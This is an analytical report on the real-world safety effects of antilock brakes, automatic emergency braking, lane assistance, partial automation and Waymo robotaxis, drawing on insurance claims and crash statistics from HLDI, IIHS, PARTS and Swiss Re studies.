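Carmakers blamed drivers. The Roanoke Times reported that surveys in North Carolina and Wisconsin found many people thought they had to pump the brake pedal, which can stop ABS from working. WardsAuto describes a French experiment in which none of 100 drivers pressed the pedal hard enough to trigger ABS on their first attempt at an emergency stop.

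Knowing about ABS seems to have helped some drivers. In a British survey by the research organization TRL, men up to 55 who had ABS but knew nothing about it reported about as many accidents as men without it, and those who knew more reported fewer. But older men with ABS reported more accidents than those without it, even if they understood it well. Drivers who learn about their brakes may also be more careful in other ways.

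The timing also fits. NHTSA, manufacturers and insurers began teaching the public about ABS in 1995. Farmer's 2001 update, which Burton and colleagues summarize, found that ABS was associated with 18% more fatal single-vehicle crashes in 1993–95 but only 4% more in the next three years. According to Kahane and Dang, Harless and Hoffer found that the early increase in run-off-road crashes came almost entirely from drivers who had been drinking.

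The problem had probably only shrunk by 2002, when many researchers thought it had gone away, and the newer studies were too small to detect what remained. With 13 years of data, Kahane and Dang found that fatal run-off-road crashes were still 9% higher with ABS, and that the increase was similar in older and newer cars. Misuse is also a better explanation for a missing benefit than for extra crashes. A driver who pumps the pedal loses much of the benefit of ABS, but it isn't clear why that would make the car more likely to leave the road than a car with ordinary brakes.

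### Did drivers take more risks?

Perhaps drivers felt safer and took less care, as people may when they have insurance. The Munich researchers had set out to test this idea, and identified six ways drivers might offset the benefit of ABS, such as paying less attention. Norwegian taxi drivers with ABS followed the car ahead more closely than those without. Evans found that owners of ABS cars in Oregon had 18% more speeding convictions relative to other offences, though he warned that the cars' model year could explain the difference.

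More direct tests found no sign that ABS changed how people drove. For *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent people instrumented cars for two months, one month with ABS and one without. Speed, following distance, steering and lane changes did not differ significantly. In another NHTSA study, researchers measured passing cars' speeds with a laser gun and also found no effect. Evans argued that even a small increase in speed could produce many more rollovers, and an experiment with six cars can't rule out a small increase. But if ABS had led drivers to follow too closely, they should have hit the car ahead more often, and on wet roads drivers with ABS hit it less often.

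### The run-off-road increase

NHTSA also considered whether ABS could cause drivers who panic and steer sharply while braking to run off the road. If the front wheels lock, the car skids straight ahead regardless of steering. ABS keeps the wheels from locking, so a sharp turn can take the car off the road. In NHTSA's simulator and track experiments, however, drivers who braked and steered hard at the same time seldom ran off the road. The experiments covered only one kind of emergency, another car pulling out at an intersection, so they are not conclusive.

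Kahane and Dang found the increase on wet, snowy or icy roads separately in General Motors cars, other makes, models that got ABS after 1993 and models that had dropped it as standard equipment. The increase therefore doesn't seem to be an accident of which cars had ABS. In the last group, the cars without ABS were the newer ones, so a general tendency for newer models to run off the road can't explain the result.

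Kahane and Dang suggest that braking on a wet road uses up so much of the tyres' grip that even moderate steering can start a sideways slide, which ABS can't correct. That would fit the large rise in cars hitting objects side-on, but they say they have no convincing explanation. The question matters less for new cars, because electronic stability control does correct such slides. Kahane and Dang estimate that ABS and stability control together cut fatal run-off-road crashes of cars by 30%.

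### Motorcycles

In 2013 HLDI estimated that motorcycles with optional ABS had 20% fewer collision claims than the same models without it. A larger effect than in cars is plausible, because a motorcycle almost always falls if its front wheel locks, and riders who fear this may brake too gently to stop in time.

Since these riders had chosen to pay extra for ABS, they might have been more careful than the others. HLDI tested this in *Evaluation of motorcycle antilock braking systems* (2014) by looking at how often the same people made claims on their cars. Insurers generally used different policy numbers for a customer's car and motorcycle, so HLDI matched policies by insurer, gender, marital status, date of birth, zip code and state. It discarded the roughly 13% of matches that involved more than one car or motorcycle policy. It then sorted riders into four groups by their car claim frequency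 and added the group to its regression as a covariate.

Careful riders choosing ABS could explain the 20% reduction in claims only if people with few car claims also had few motorcycle claims and were more likely to buy ABS. Riders with more than two car claims per five insured years did have 64% more motorcycle collision claims than riders with none, but they were also slightly more likely to have ABS. Motorcycles with ABS made up 32% of their exposure, compared with 26% for riders with no car claims. Adjusting for car claims therefore changed the estimated reduction only from 20% to 21%.

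The matched data for these models contained 622 motorcycle claims, so the 20% figure is imprecise. If the claims were split between the two groups as the exposure and estimated effect imply, the interval runs from about 3% to 34%. The small change after adjustment is more informative, because both estimates use the same claims. HLDI also ran the test on a larger set of motorcycles with 14,311 claims, including models with ABS as standard, and the estimate was 28% both before and after adjustment.

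This is good evidence that ABS buyers are not more careful people, but weaker evidence that they ride as much as other riders. Someone who bought ABS and rode only on sunny weekends would have few motorcycle claims, whatever their record in a car.

Basch, Moore and Hellinga's *Evaluation of Motorcycle Antilock Braking Systems*, HLDI's conference paper on the same test, reports that NHTSA found no significant effect of motorcycle ABS in 2010. NHTSA had again compared crashes that ABS should affect with crashes that it shouldn't, and acknowledged that the two were hard to tell apart. If ABS also prevents some crashes in the comparison group, this method will understate its benefit. HLDI avoids that problem by measuring claims per insured vehicle year.

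Basch and colleagues also cite an HLDI finding that ABS reduced motorcycle collision claims by 30% in the first 90 days of a policy and by 19% afterwards. Some new policies belong to new riders or to people on unfamiliar motorcycles, so ABS may help most when the rider has the least experience. With cars, the benefit seems to have grown as drivers got used to the brakes.

HLDI's latest update, *Evaluation of motorcycle antilock braking systems* (2025), covers 59 kinds of motorcycle on which ABS was optional and the vehicle identification number showed whether a motorcycle had it. HLDI could therefore compare otherwise identical models without relying on a manufacturer's list. The data covered 2.4 million insured vehicle years of collision exposure and 49,612 collision claims, more than six times as many claims as in the 2013 study. Motorcycles with ABS had 25% fewer collision claims, 16%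 fewer bodily injury liability claims and 29% fewer medical payments claims. The average payment did not change significantly.

Before adjustment, collision claims were only 14% lower with ABS. The regression raised the estimate to 25%, which implies that motorcycles with ABS would otherwise have had more claims than those without it, because of the models, their riders or where the riders lived. A shift this large is a reason for some caution about the exact figure, especially because the regression did not include riders' car claims. Collision claims were 31% lower with ABS for sport and sport touring models, but only 11% lower for supersport models, which often have high claim frequencies to begin with.

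## Automatic braking and lane assistance in the claims record

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something and the driver hasn't reacted. It has clearly reduced insurance claims, unlike antilock brakes, which did well on test tracks but made little difference to claims. The reduction varies by type of claim. Automotive Fleet's *Vehicles with Rear Autobrake Have 28% Fewer Property Damage Liability Claims* (2021) gives HLDI's pooled estimates as 3% fewer collision claims, 14% fewer property damage liability claims and nearly 25% fewer bodily injury liability claims. The effect looks much larger in police records, where automatic braking cuts rear-end crashes in half, according to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*.

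### How a 50% effect becomes a 3% effect

The claims estimates are smaller because they include crashes that automatic braking could not have prevented, such as those in which another driver hits the insured car. They therefore give a diluted version of the feature's effect on the relevant claims:

overall effect = share of claims the feature could prevent × effect on those claims

If 28% of property damage liability claims come from drivers hitting the car ahead, and automatic braking prevents half of those crashes, total claims fall by 28% × 50% = 14%. The 28% is the share that would make HLDI's estimate match the one from police records. Nobody has measured it, because HLDI's data don't include the type of crash. The table repeats the calculation for the other coverages, taking the injury figure as 24%.

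| Coverage | Reduction in claim frequency | Share of claims that braking could prevent, if it prevents half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 3% | 6% |
| Property damage liability | 14% | 28% |
| Bodily injury liability | 24% | 48% |

The shares for collision and property damage liability are at least consistent with each other. By the national averages given earlier, 1,000 cars insured for a year produce about 59 collision claims and 20 property damage liability claims. The table therefore implies about 3.5 collision claims and 5.6 property damage liability claims from drivers hitting the car ahead. These are mostly the same crashes, with one claim for each damaged car, so the two numbers should be similar. The collision number should be somewhat lower because of deductibles. (The averages come from 2022–24 models, so this is only a rough check.)

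Claims and police records show different effects of automatic braking for the same model. HLDI found that 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with automatic braking had 8% fewer property damage liability claims than those without it. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study, used police reports from 17 states and found that Rogues with automatic braking ran into the car ahead 49% less often per mile on freeways and similar roads. If the effect was the same on other roads, braking could have prevented only 16% of the Rogues' property damage liability claims, not 28%.

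Rogue drivers may have relatively few crashes of this kind, or the Rogue's braking may work less well in minor crashes that drivers report to insurers but not to the police. The formula can't distinguish these explanations, because a smaller share and a weaker effect both reduce the product. The shares in the table are therefore rough guesses.

### A check from outside insurance

Carmakers and NHTSA set up the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) in 2018. The carmakers list the equipment on each car, and MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, matches the cars to police reports. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) used data on 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers and 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. It estimated that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%. The reduction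 grew from 46% for 2015–17 models to 52% for 2021–23 models.

PARTS has no reliable record of how far each car travelled, so it uses Kahane's method and compares how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hits them from behind. If cars without automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so 510 times, the ratio is 49% lower for cars with automatic braking.

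This works only if automatic braking doesn't affect how often other drivers hit the car from behind. Evans's results for antilock brakes cast doubt on that, since cars that stopped sooner on wet roads were hit from behind more often. If automatic braking made such crashes 5% more common, the true reduction in the example would be 46%, not 49%. Cicchino's estimate for the Rogue doesn't depend on this assumption because she counted crashes per mile. She also found a 49% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 64%.

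Careful drivers are a harder problem because they are less likely than others to hit the car ahead but can do less to avoid being hit from behind. PARTS could therefore attribute the effect of their caution to the equipment. It adjusts for factors such as age, alcohol and distraction, but it can't adjust for every difference between drivers. Still, caution probably doesn't account for much of a 49% reduction, especially since many of these cars had automatic braking as standard.

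The carmakers in PARTS want their equipment to look good. PARTS also doesn't publish results for individual manufacturers, so readers can't tell whether some systems are much worse than others. But insurers' and carmakers' separate data both show a substantial benefit from automatic braking, even though the two groups disagreed publicly about antilock brakes.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimated that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes with a moderate or worse injury by 55%, and those with a serious or fatal injury by 42%. If the 55% figure applies to bodily injury liability claims, automatic braking could prevent about 44% of those claims, a little below the 48% in the table. Speed may explain the smaller effect on the worst crashes, since Cicchino notes that automatic braking works less well at high speeds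 and with motorcycles and trucks.

Estimates for pedestrians differ much more. IIHS found that systems able to recognize pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%, whereas PARTS put the reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists at 8.5%. An earlier PARTS study detected no effect. Claims data can't resolve the disagreement because bodily injury liability totals combine injuries to pedestrians with injuries to other drivers.

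### Crashes that only insurers see

By contrast, the collisions that rear automatic braking is meant to prevent, in which a reversing car hits something, are common in claims but rare in police reports. Drivers seldom tell the police when they reverse into a bollard, and PARTS excludes reversing cars from its front-to-rear crashes. Automotive Fleet reports HLDI's finding that collision claims for less than $2,000 of rear damage made up 17% of all collision claims in 2010–17 and cost more than $8 billion.

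HLDI estimated that rear automatic braking reduced collision claims by 10% and property damage liability claims by 28%. Rear damage costing less than $2,000 accounted for 17% of collision claims. If all the prevented collision claims were of this kind, the feature would have prevented about 59% of them (10% ÷ 17%). This figure is approximate because some of these claims were for cars that another driver had hit from behind, and some reversing crashes cost more than $2,000. Rear cameras and parking sensors, which leave the braking to the driver, each reduced property damage liability claims by only 5%.

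Rear automatic braking reduced property damage liability claims twice as much as front automatic braking, but it had relatively little effect on injury claims. Front braking cut bodily injury liability claims by nearly a quarter. An insurer concerned about repair bills and a regulator concerned about injuries could therefore reasonably prefer different features.

### Why the average claim costs more

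Cars with automatic braking and lane assistance have fewer claims, but each claim tends to cost more. *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* (Moore, 2026) describes an HLDI comparison of otherwise identical 2017–22 cars with and without a bundle of assistance features. Moore is chief insurance operations officer at IIHS and HLDI.

| Coverage | Claim frequency | Claim severity | Overall loss |
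|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | About 10% lower | About 10% higher | About 5% lower |
| Property damage liability | Almost 40% lower | 15% higher | Almost 30% lower |

The collision figures don't quite match, because a 10% drop in frequency and a 10% rise in severity would reduce overall loss by only 1%. Rounding could explain the difference. For example, a 12% drop in frequency and an 8% rise in severity would reduce overall loss by 5%.

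Costly sensors, which often need calibration after replacement, can help explain the rise under collision coverage. But property damage liability pays for the other person's car, and there is no reason to expect drivers with sensors to hit cars with sensors more often than other drivers do. Moore attributes the rise under that coverage to the loss of cheap, low-speed claims.

The prevented claims could have been only somewhat cheaper than average. At the national average of $6,015, 100 property damage liability claims cost $601,500. If frequency fell 40% and severity rose 15%, 60 claims would remain at about $6,917 each, or about $415,000 in total. The 40 prevented claims would have cost the other $186,500, or about $4,700 each.

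For collision coverage, the same calculation with the 12% and 8% figures gives about $4,200 for each prevented claim, compared with a national average of $10,267. The prevented claims would therefore have to be much cheaper than average to explain the whole increase. Sensors are probably part of the reason, as Moore also thinks, but so many collision claims are small that these totals aren't enough to determine how much they contribute.

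Other HLDI results also show a drop in cheap claims. Carrier Management (2022) reports that rear automatic braking on General Motors cars reduced the frequency of claims below $2,000 by more than 20%, and that the average collision claim rose. In most of the examples that HLDI presented, the loss of cheap claims raised the average, although front braking might have been expected to lower it by slowing the car before the crashes it doesn't prevent.

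Overall loss understates what drivers gain from these features, because a driver who avoids a crash doesn't pay a deductible either.

### Lane assistance

Lane departure warning alerts a driver whose car is drifting out of its lane. Lane departure prevention, also called lane keeping assistance, steers the car back. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane, and the driver has to switch it on.

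The earliest claims results for lane departure warning were discouraging. According to Claims Journal, HLDI found in 2012 that Buicks and Mercedes with the warning had more claims than those without it, both for damage to vehicles and for injuries to the cars' own occupants, though the increases were not statistically significant. Volvos with the warning had fewer claims under most coverages, but they also had automatic braking, which probably explains the reduction.

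IIHS calculated that lane departure warning on every vehicle could prevent or mitigate up to 7,529 fatal crashes, if it always worked and drivers always responded. Later US studies of police-reported crashes, cited by Cicchino, found that lane departure warning and prevention modestly reduced the relevant types of crash, by 7% to 12%.

Dilution can explain why a benefit of that size wouldn't appear in claims. Suppose that drifting out of the lane causes 10% of claims (an invented figure) and that lane assistance prevents 11% of those. Total claims would then fall by 1.1% (10% × 11%). Under the standard error formula given earlier, an analyst would need about 63,000 claims in each group for a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. The 14% effect of automatic braking on property damage liability would require about 340 claims in each group for the same chance.

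Leaving the road is much more common in fatal crashes than in crashes generally, so lane assistance could save a worthwhile number of lives without noticeably changing claim frequency. But this dilution can't turn a reduction in claims into an increase, so it doesn't explain why the Buicks and Mercedes had more claims. Chance is the simplest explanation, given the uncertainty in those estimates.

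HLDI suggested that false alarms might lead drivers to ignore the warnings or turn them off, but acknowledged that this wouldn't explain an increase in claims. Cicchino cites a study in which only about half of drivers kept lane departure prevention on, even in cars that remembered the setting from the previous trip. Drivers of the Nissan Rogue had to turn it on again for every trip, so even fewer of them probably used it.

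Switching off adds another term to the formula:

overall effect = share of claims the feature could prevent × share of driving with it on × effect while it is on

An 11% reduction among equipped cars could mean a 22% reduction while the system is on, if drivers use it half the time and the risk is otherwise the same.

PARTS compared the three kinds of lane assistance, using crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. It left out sideswipes because police reports often don't show which car drifted. The table shows its November 2025 results alongside those of the first PARTS study, *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues.

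| Equipment | First study, all crashes | November 2025, all crashes | November 2025, moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Warning and prevention | 8% fewer | 5.3% fewer | 9.2% fewer |
| Warning, prevention and centring | 9% fewer | 4.4% fewer | 10.6% fewer |

Lane systems that steer seem to reduce crashes slightly, and there is no sign that lane centring adds any benefit. The reductions look larger for injury crashes, but PARTS found no significant difference between the injury levels. Systems that intervene also prevent more front-to-rear crashes than systems that only warn. Aukema and colleagues estimated a 16% reduction from forward collision warning alone and 49% from warning with automatic braking. IIHS's estimate for warning alone was higher, at 27%, but still well below its estimate for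 automatic braking.

### Bundles in the Mazda study

HLDI's Mazda study, which IIHS summarized in March 2026, examined these features in bundles. Cars with the most basic bundle, which had only front automatic braking with forward collision warning, had 13% fewer property damage liability claims and 9% fewer bodily injury liability claims. The fullest bundle added pedestrian detection, rear automatic braking, lane departure warning and prevention, adaptive cruise control, high-beam assist and Driver Attention Alert. Cars with that bundle had 39% fewer property damage liability claims and 21% fewer bodily injury liability claims, though the bodily injury result was not statistically significant.

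The additional features may not account for all of the 26-percentage-point difference between 13% and 39%. Mazda put the bigger bundles on newer cars and kept improving the older features, so the fullest bundle also had better front braking than the basic one. PARTS estimated that automatic braking prevented more crashes in later model years, which suggests that such improvements can matter.

Borrowing estimates from other studies doesn't establish how much each feature contributed to the bundle's 39% reduction. Front and rear braking prevent different crashes, so their effects on total claims should roughly add up. Mazda's 13% for front braking plus HLDI's earlier 28% for rear braking makes 41%, more than the whole bundle's 39%. Taken literally, this would mean that better front braking, pedestrian detection and lane assistance together had no effect. More likely, rear braking had a smaller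 effect on the Mazdas than in HLDI's earlier work, but the 39% could still be divided among the features in many ways.

This hardly matters to an insurer, which covers the whole car and can base the price on the bundle. It matters much more to a regulator deciding which feature to require or a manufacturer deciding which one to drop.

Researchers can also lose the chance to separate the effects of different features. Aukema and colleagues could compare forward collision warning with automatic braking because some cars had only the warning. By the later PARTS studies, few newer models came with the warning alone, and PARTS stopped estimating its effect separately. Cars without automatic braking were also becoming scarce. For 2020 and later models, PARTS had to subtract an adjustment from its estimates to avoid crediting automatic braking with the generally lower crash rates of new cars.

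### Partial automation

Partial automation combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, so that the car steers itself and keeps its distance from the car ahead. The driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. More than half of new models offered it in 2023, according to IIHS (2024), and some carmakers have promoted it as a safety feature.

HLDI's claims data don't show an added benefit from partial automation. Nissan Rogues with automatic braking showed an 8% reduction in property damage liability claims, and the reduction was no greater for those that also had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system. Among 2013–17 BMWs and Minis, automatic braking reduced these claims by 13%, and cars that also had adaptive cruise control showed a 25% reduction. Adding BMW's partial automation made no further significant difference.

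Even the apparent benefit of BMW's cruise control is doubtful. Cicchino found that BMWs with cruise control also had a better version of automatic braking, which used a camera as well as radar. On some models the basic version worked only up to 35 mph, while the better one worked at all speeds. HLDI's comparison therefore couldn't show whether the cruise control or the better automatic braking had prevented the claims.

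Claims are a weak test of partial automation because drivers use it mainly on freeways. Cicchino calculated that only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end or unintentional lane departure crashes on interstate highways. If drivers used partial automation for half of their driving there, a perfect system could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, and automatic braking already prevents some of those. The share of claims would be even smaller because many claims are for parking bumps.

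The same dilution would hide harm. If partial automation made these freeway crashes 50% more likely while it was on, the total would rise by only about 1.5%. Harm is a real possibility, because several studies have found that drivers look away from the road more when they use partial automation. HLDI's result is good evidence that the system doesn't cut claims by 10%, but it is weak evidence on whether the system makes freeway driving safer or more dangerous.

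Cicchino tried to avoid this problem by looking only at the relevant types of crash on freeways and similar roads. The results for the Rogue looked impressive at first. The table compares Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had only automatic braking (for rear-end crashes) or only lane departure warning and prevention (for lane departures).

| Type of crash | Freeways and similar roads | Other roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
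|---|---|---|
| Running into the car ahead | 26% lower (0% to 45%) | 43% lower (20% to 59%) |
| Lane departure | 25% lower (0% to 44%) | 31% lower (7% to 49%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The differences were at least as large on slow roads as on freeways, even though drivers seldom use ProPILOT Assist on slow roads and its lane centring works there only behind another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference, so the freeway results alone don't show that ProPILOT Assist prevents crashes.

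Better headlights are one possible reason that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had fewer crashes. IIHS rated the headlights on Rogues of that period poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better ones. These cars had 43% fewer lane departure crashes on freeways in the dark than Rogues with only warning and prevention. Other IIHS research found that the better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%. Headlights may therefore account for only part of the difference, though the 43% figure is very uncertain because there were so few crashes. They are also a less convincing explanation for the difference in rear-end crashes, since drivers can see the taillights of the car ahead. Perhaps people who paid for ProPILOT Assist drove more carefully or on different roads.

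According to Cicchino's paper, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had a 34% lower rate of lane departure crashes on freeways than Rogues with no lane assistance. IIHS's news release gives the figure as 44%, which doesn't match the paper's rate ratio of 0.66.

Cicchino found no significant difference in lane departures between BMWs with partial automation and those with only warning and prevention. The estimate was 11% lower with partial automation, but the interval ran from 32% lower to 17% higher. She also cites a study of General Motors' Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in crash risk on freeways. These systems were all fairly early, and newer ones may do better.

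A better study would need data on when each driver had the system on, because usage varies widely. In one trial of Volvo's system, individual drivers used it for between 0.2% and 65% of their freeway miles. In another study, the owners of 28% of the cars with Super Cruise never used it.

Comparing crash rates can mislead when the systems are used on different kinds of roads. Tesla has published crash rates with Autopilot on and with only its active safety features on. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads with or without it. Cicchino cites a 2024 analysis by Goodall that adjusted for road type and found a smaller difference between the two rates than Tesla had reported.

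## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers by liability claims

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel, so a liability claim against one is evidence about the driving system. A claim against a partly automated car may instead involve a crash that happened while its owner was driving. In 2022 Waymo began working with Swiss Re, a reinsurer (an insurer of other insurers), to compare its claims with those of human drivers. Their two studies are the clearest use so far of claims to measure harm from an AI system. They found roughly 90% fewer claims for Waymo than for human drivers. It seems safe to conclude that Waymo causes far fewer claims, but the exact percentage is less certain.

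### How the comparison works

*Comparative safety performance of autonomous and human drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues) counts third-party liability claims per mile driven. Swiss Re supplied the human benchmark, which drew on more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles of private-car driving.

Crashes are more common in some places than others, so the benchmark weights the human claim rate in each zip code by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose 70% of Waymo's miles were in a zip code where human drivers have 4 claims per million miles, and 30% were in one where they have 2. The benchmark would be 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4 claims per million miles.

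Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* summarizes the 2024 follow-up, which used more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of human driving. The follow-up added a second benchmark, limited to 2018–21 models with equipment such as automatic emergency braking. This benchmark addresses the objection that Waymo had only shown that new cars are safer than old ones.

The second benchmark was only slightly stricter. Waymo's percentages imply that drivers of the newer cars had about 18% fewer property damage claims and 23% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general. HLDI's pooled estimates for automatic braking alone were similar, so a gap of this size is plausible.

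### Results at 3.8 and 25.3 million miles

In the 2023 study, which covered San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims and no bodily injury claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 and 1.11 for human drivers. By the end of July 2024, Waymo's cars had driven 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, with nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims.

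With so few claims, the standard error formula used earlier is unreliable, and it fails when the count is zero. An exact Poisson interval works better. For two claims, the upper limit is 7.22, the average at which chance would produce two or fewer claims only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.24, the average at which chance would produce two or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by the 26 claims expected from human drivers gives 0.9% to 28% of the human rate, or a reduction of 72% to 99%.

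The table applies this calculation to each result. The claim counts for 2023 and the expected claims for newer cars are worked out from the published rates and percentages.

| Comparison | Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, all drivers | Property damage | 3 | 12 | 76% | 29% to 95% |
| 2023, all drivers | Bodily injury | 0 | 4 | 100% | 13% to 100% |
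| 2024, all drivers | Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| 2024, all drivers | Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |
| 2024, newer cars | Property damage | 9 | 64 | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| 2024, newer cars | Bodily injury | 2 | 20 | 90% | 64% to 99% |

In 2023 Waymo announced that its technology had "completely eliminated" bodily injury claims. Human drivers would have had only about a 1.5% chance of covering the distance Waymo's cars had driven without such a claim, so the result was evidence of an improvement, but the improvement could have been as small as 13%. The 2024 results are much stronger evidence.

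### What the intervals leave out

These intervals treat the human benchmark as exact. The benchmark is based on half a million claims, so chance matters little, but it could still be wrong because insurers often have to estimate mileage. Private motor policies cover a period rather than a distance. If people drove 20% further than estimated, the expected number of property damage claims would be 65 instead of 78, and Waymo's reduction would be 86% instead of 88%. The benchmark would have to be about 3.6 times the true rate for the bodily injury interval to include no improvement.

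Swiss Re's raw figures work out to about 4.8 claims per million miles in the first study and 2.5 in the second, presumably because the underlying data changed. The benchmark matched to Waymo's zip codes fell only from 4.4 to 4.1, which is reassuring. Waymo's 11 claims would be an 83% reduction even against the raw 2.5.

The result could also change as open claims close and late ones arrive. Both bodily injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the result. They might close without a payment, which would improve Waymo's result, but more claims might also follow. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, lists Waymo's mileage by year. Its figures imply that about 60% of the 25.3 million miles came in the last seven months, and injured people often take longer than seven months to claim. If three more injury claims arrived, the reduction in injury claims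 would be 81%, with an interval of 55% to 94%.

The results also give no information about deaths. At the rate Teoh and colleagues calculate, human drivers would have about 0.6 fatal crashes in 25.3 million miles, so robotaxis with the same rate would probably have had none over that distance.

### Crashes for which someone else pays

Waymo describes liability claims as a proxy for collisions that its cars cause. Tilia Gode, its head of risk and insurance and a co-author of both studies, told NBC Bay Area that the claims are "not a perfect metric" because insurers pay claims for reasons other than responsibility. A bigger problem, which also arose with antilock brakes, is that if a robotaxi brakes unpredictably and another car hits it from behind, the other driver's insurer usually pays.

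Teoh and colleagues avoid this problem by counting crashes regardless of fault. NHTSA has required operators of automated vehicles to report their crashes since 2021, and until 2025 the rule covered even trivial contact. Drivers don't report such minor crashes to the police, so the researchers read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of them.

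Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. That difference was not quite statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that robotaxis provoke such crashes.

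Fault would roughly explain the difference between the 68% reduction and the claims results. The researchers thought Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes, or 0.20 per million miles. If human drivers are to blame for about half of their crashes, their at-fault rate is about 2.0 per million miles, and Waymo's is 90% lower.

Judgements about which crashes people would report are unavoidably subjective. As a check, Teoh and colleagues found that the operators' reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the reportable ones. They concluded that their count was conservative. But applying those percentages to the crashes in each group gives about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted, though police may take more interest in a robotaxi than in an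 ordinary car. If Waymo's count were too low by the same proportion, its rate would still be about 64% below human drivers'.

The operators also write the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to extract facts from similar reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang thinks the operators' wording caused the errors. Human readers may do better, but they depend on the same accounts. A person making a liability claim has a financial reason to give the other side of the story.

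### Which streets, and which miles

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, more than ten times the distance in the 2024 claims study. It uses crashes rather than insurance claims, and compares them with police records of human drivers' crashes on surface streets. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure implies about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. The exact 95% confidence interval for that reduction is 85% to 99%.

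These percentages depend heavily on the benchmark, particularly in San Francisco. The table gives injury crashes per million miles for human drivers according to Waymo and to Teoh and colleagues. Waymo adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, so the last column includes the same allowance for the IIHS study.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS study | IIHS study, with unreported crashes |
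|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

Unreported crashes explain the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but little of it in San Francisco. Waymo's San Francisco benchmark gives more weight to the parts of the city where Waymo drives most, while the IIHS study uses the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's current rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark but only 64% below the adjusted IIHS figure. Waymo's weighting is better in principle, because busy streets are more dangerous. But it more than triples the number of crashes expected from human drivers, so the 90% figure depends heavily on it.

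Swiss Re's benchmark needs a similar adjustment, and zip codes are a fairly crude way to make it. Insurers usually classify a private car by where its owner lives, so if a suburban commuter crashes downtown, the claim may count towards the suburb. That would make the downtown benchmark too low and understate Waymo's advantage.

Freeway driving probably biases the comparison in the same direction. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study period, but an ordinary motor policy covers freeway driving, which produces fewer crashes per mile. Teoh and colleagues found that 22% of human drivers' crashes in these areas were on freeways. If freeways carried 40% of the miles (an invented figure), the crash rate on other roads would be 1.3 times the overall average.

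Measuring exposure in miles instead of vehicle years also makes a large difference, because a robotaxi is on the road most of the day. Suppose it covers 50,000 miles a year and a private car 12,000. At the rates in the 2024 study, the robotaxi would have about 0.018 property damage claims a year and the private car 0.037. The reduction would be 52% per vehicle year, compared with 88% per mile. Miles are the fairer unit for comparing drivers, but a city estimating how much damage a fleet will do needs the total number of claims.

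Robotaxis drive many of their miles empty, with no occupants to injure in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Property damage claims avoid this problem, so they are worth reporting alongside injuries.

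### A fleet owner's claims and a company's study

A company that owns a whole fleet may handle damage differently from a private driver. For example, Jang found 791 crashes in the federal reports in which only the automated vehicle needed towing, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Operators tow cars that can't resume driving on their own, even after a minor collision, so a towed robotaxi is poor evidence of a serious crash.

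If Waymo paid for scratched doors directly, insurance claims could undercount the damage its cars cause. But private drivers sometimes settle that way too, and people may be quicker to claim against a large company whose cars record their surroundings.

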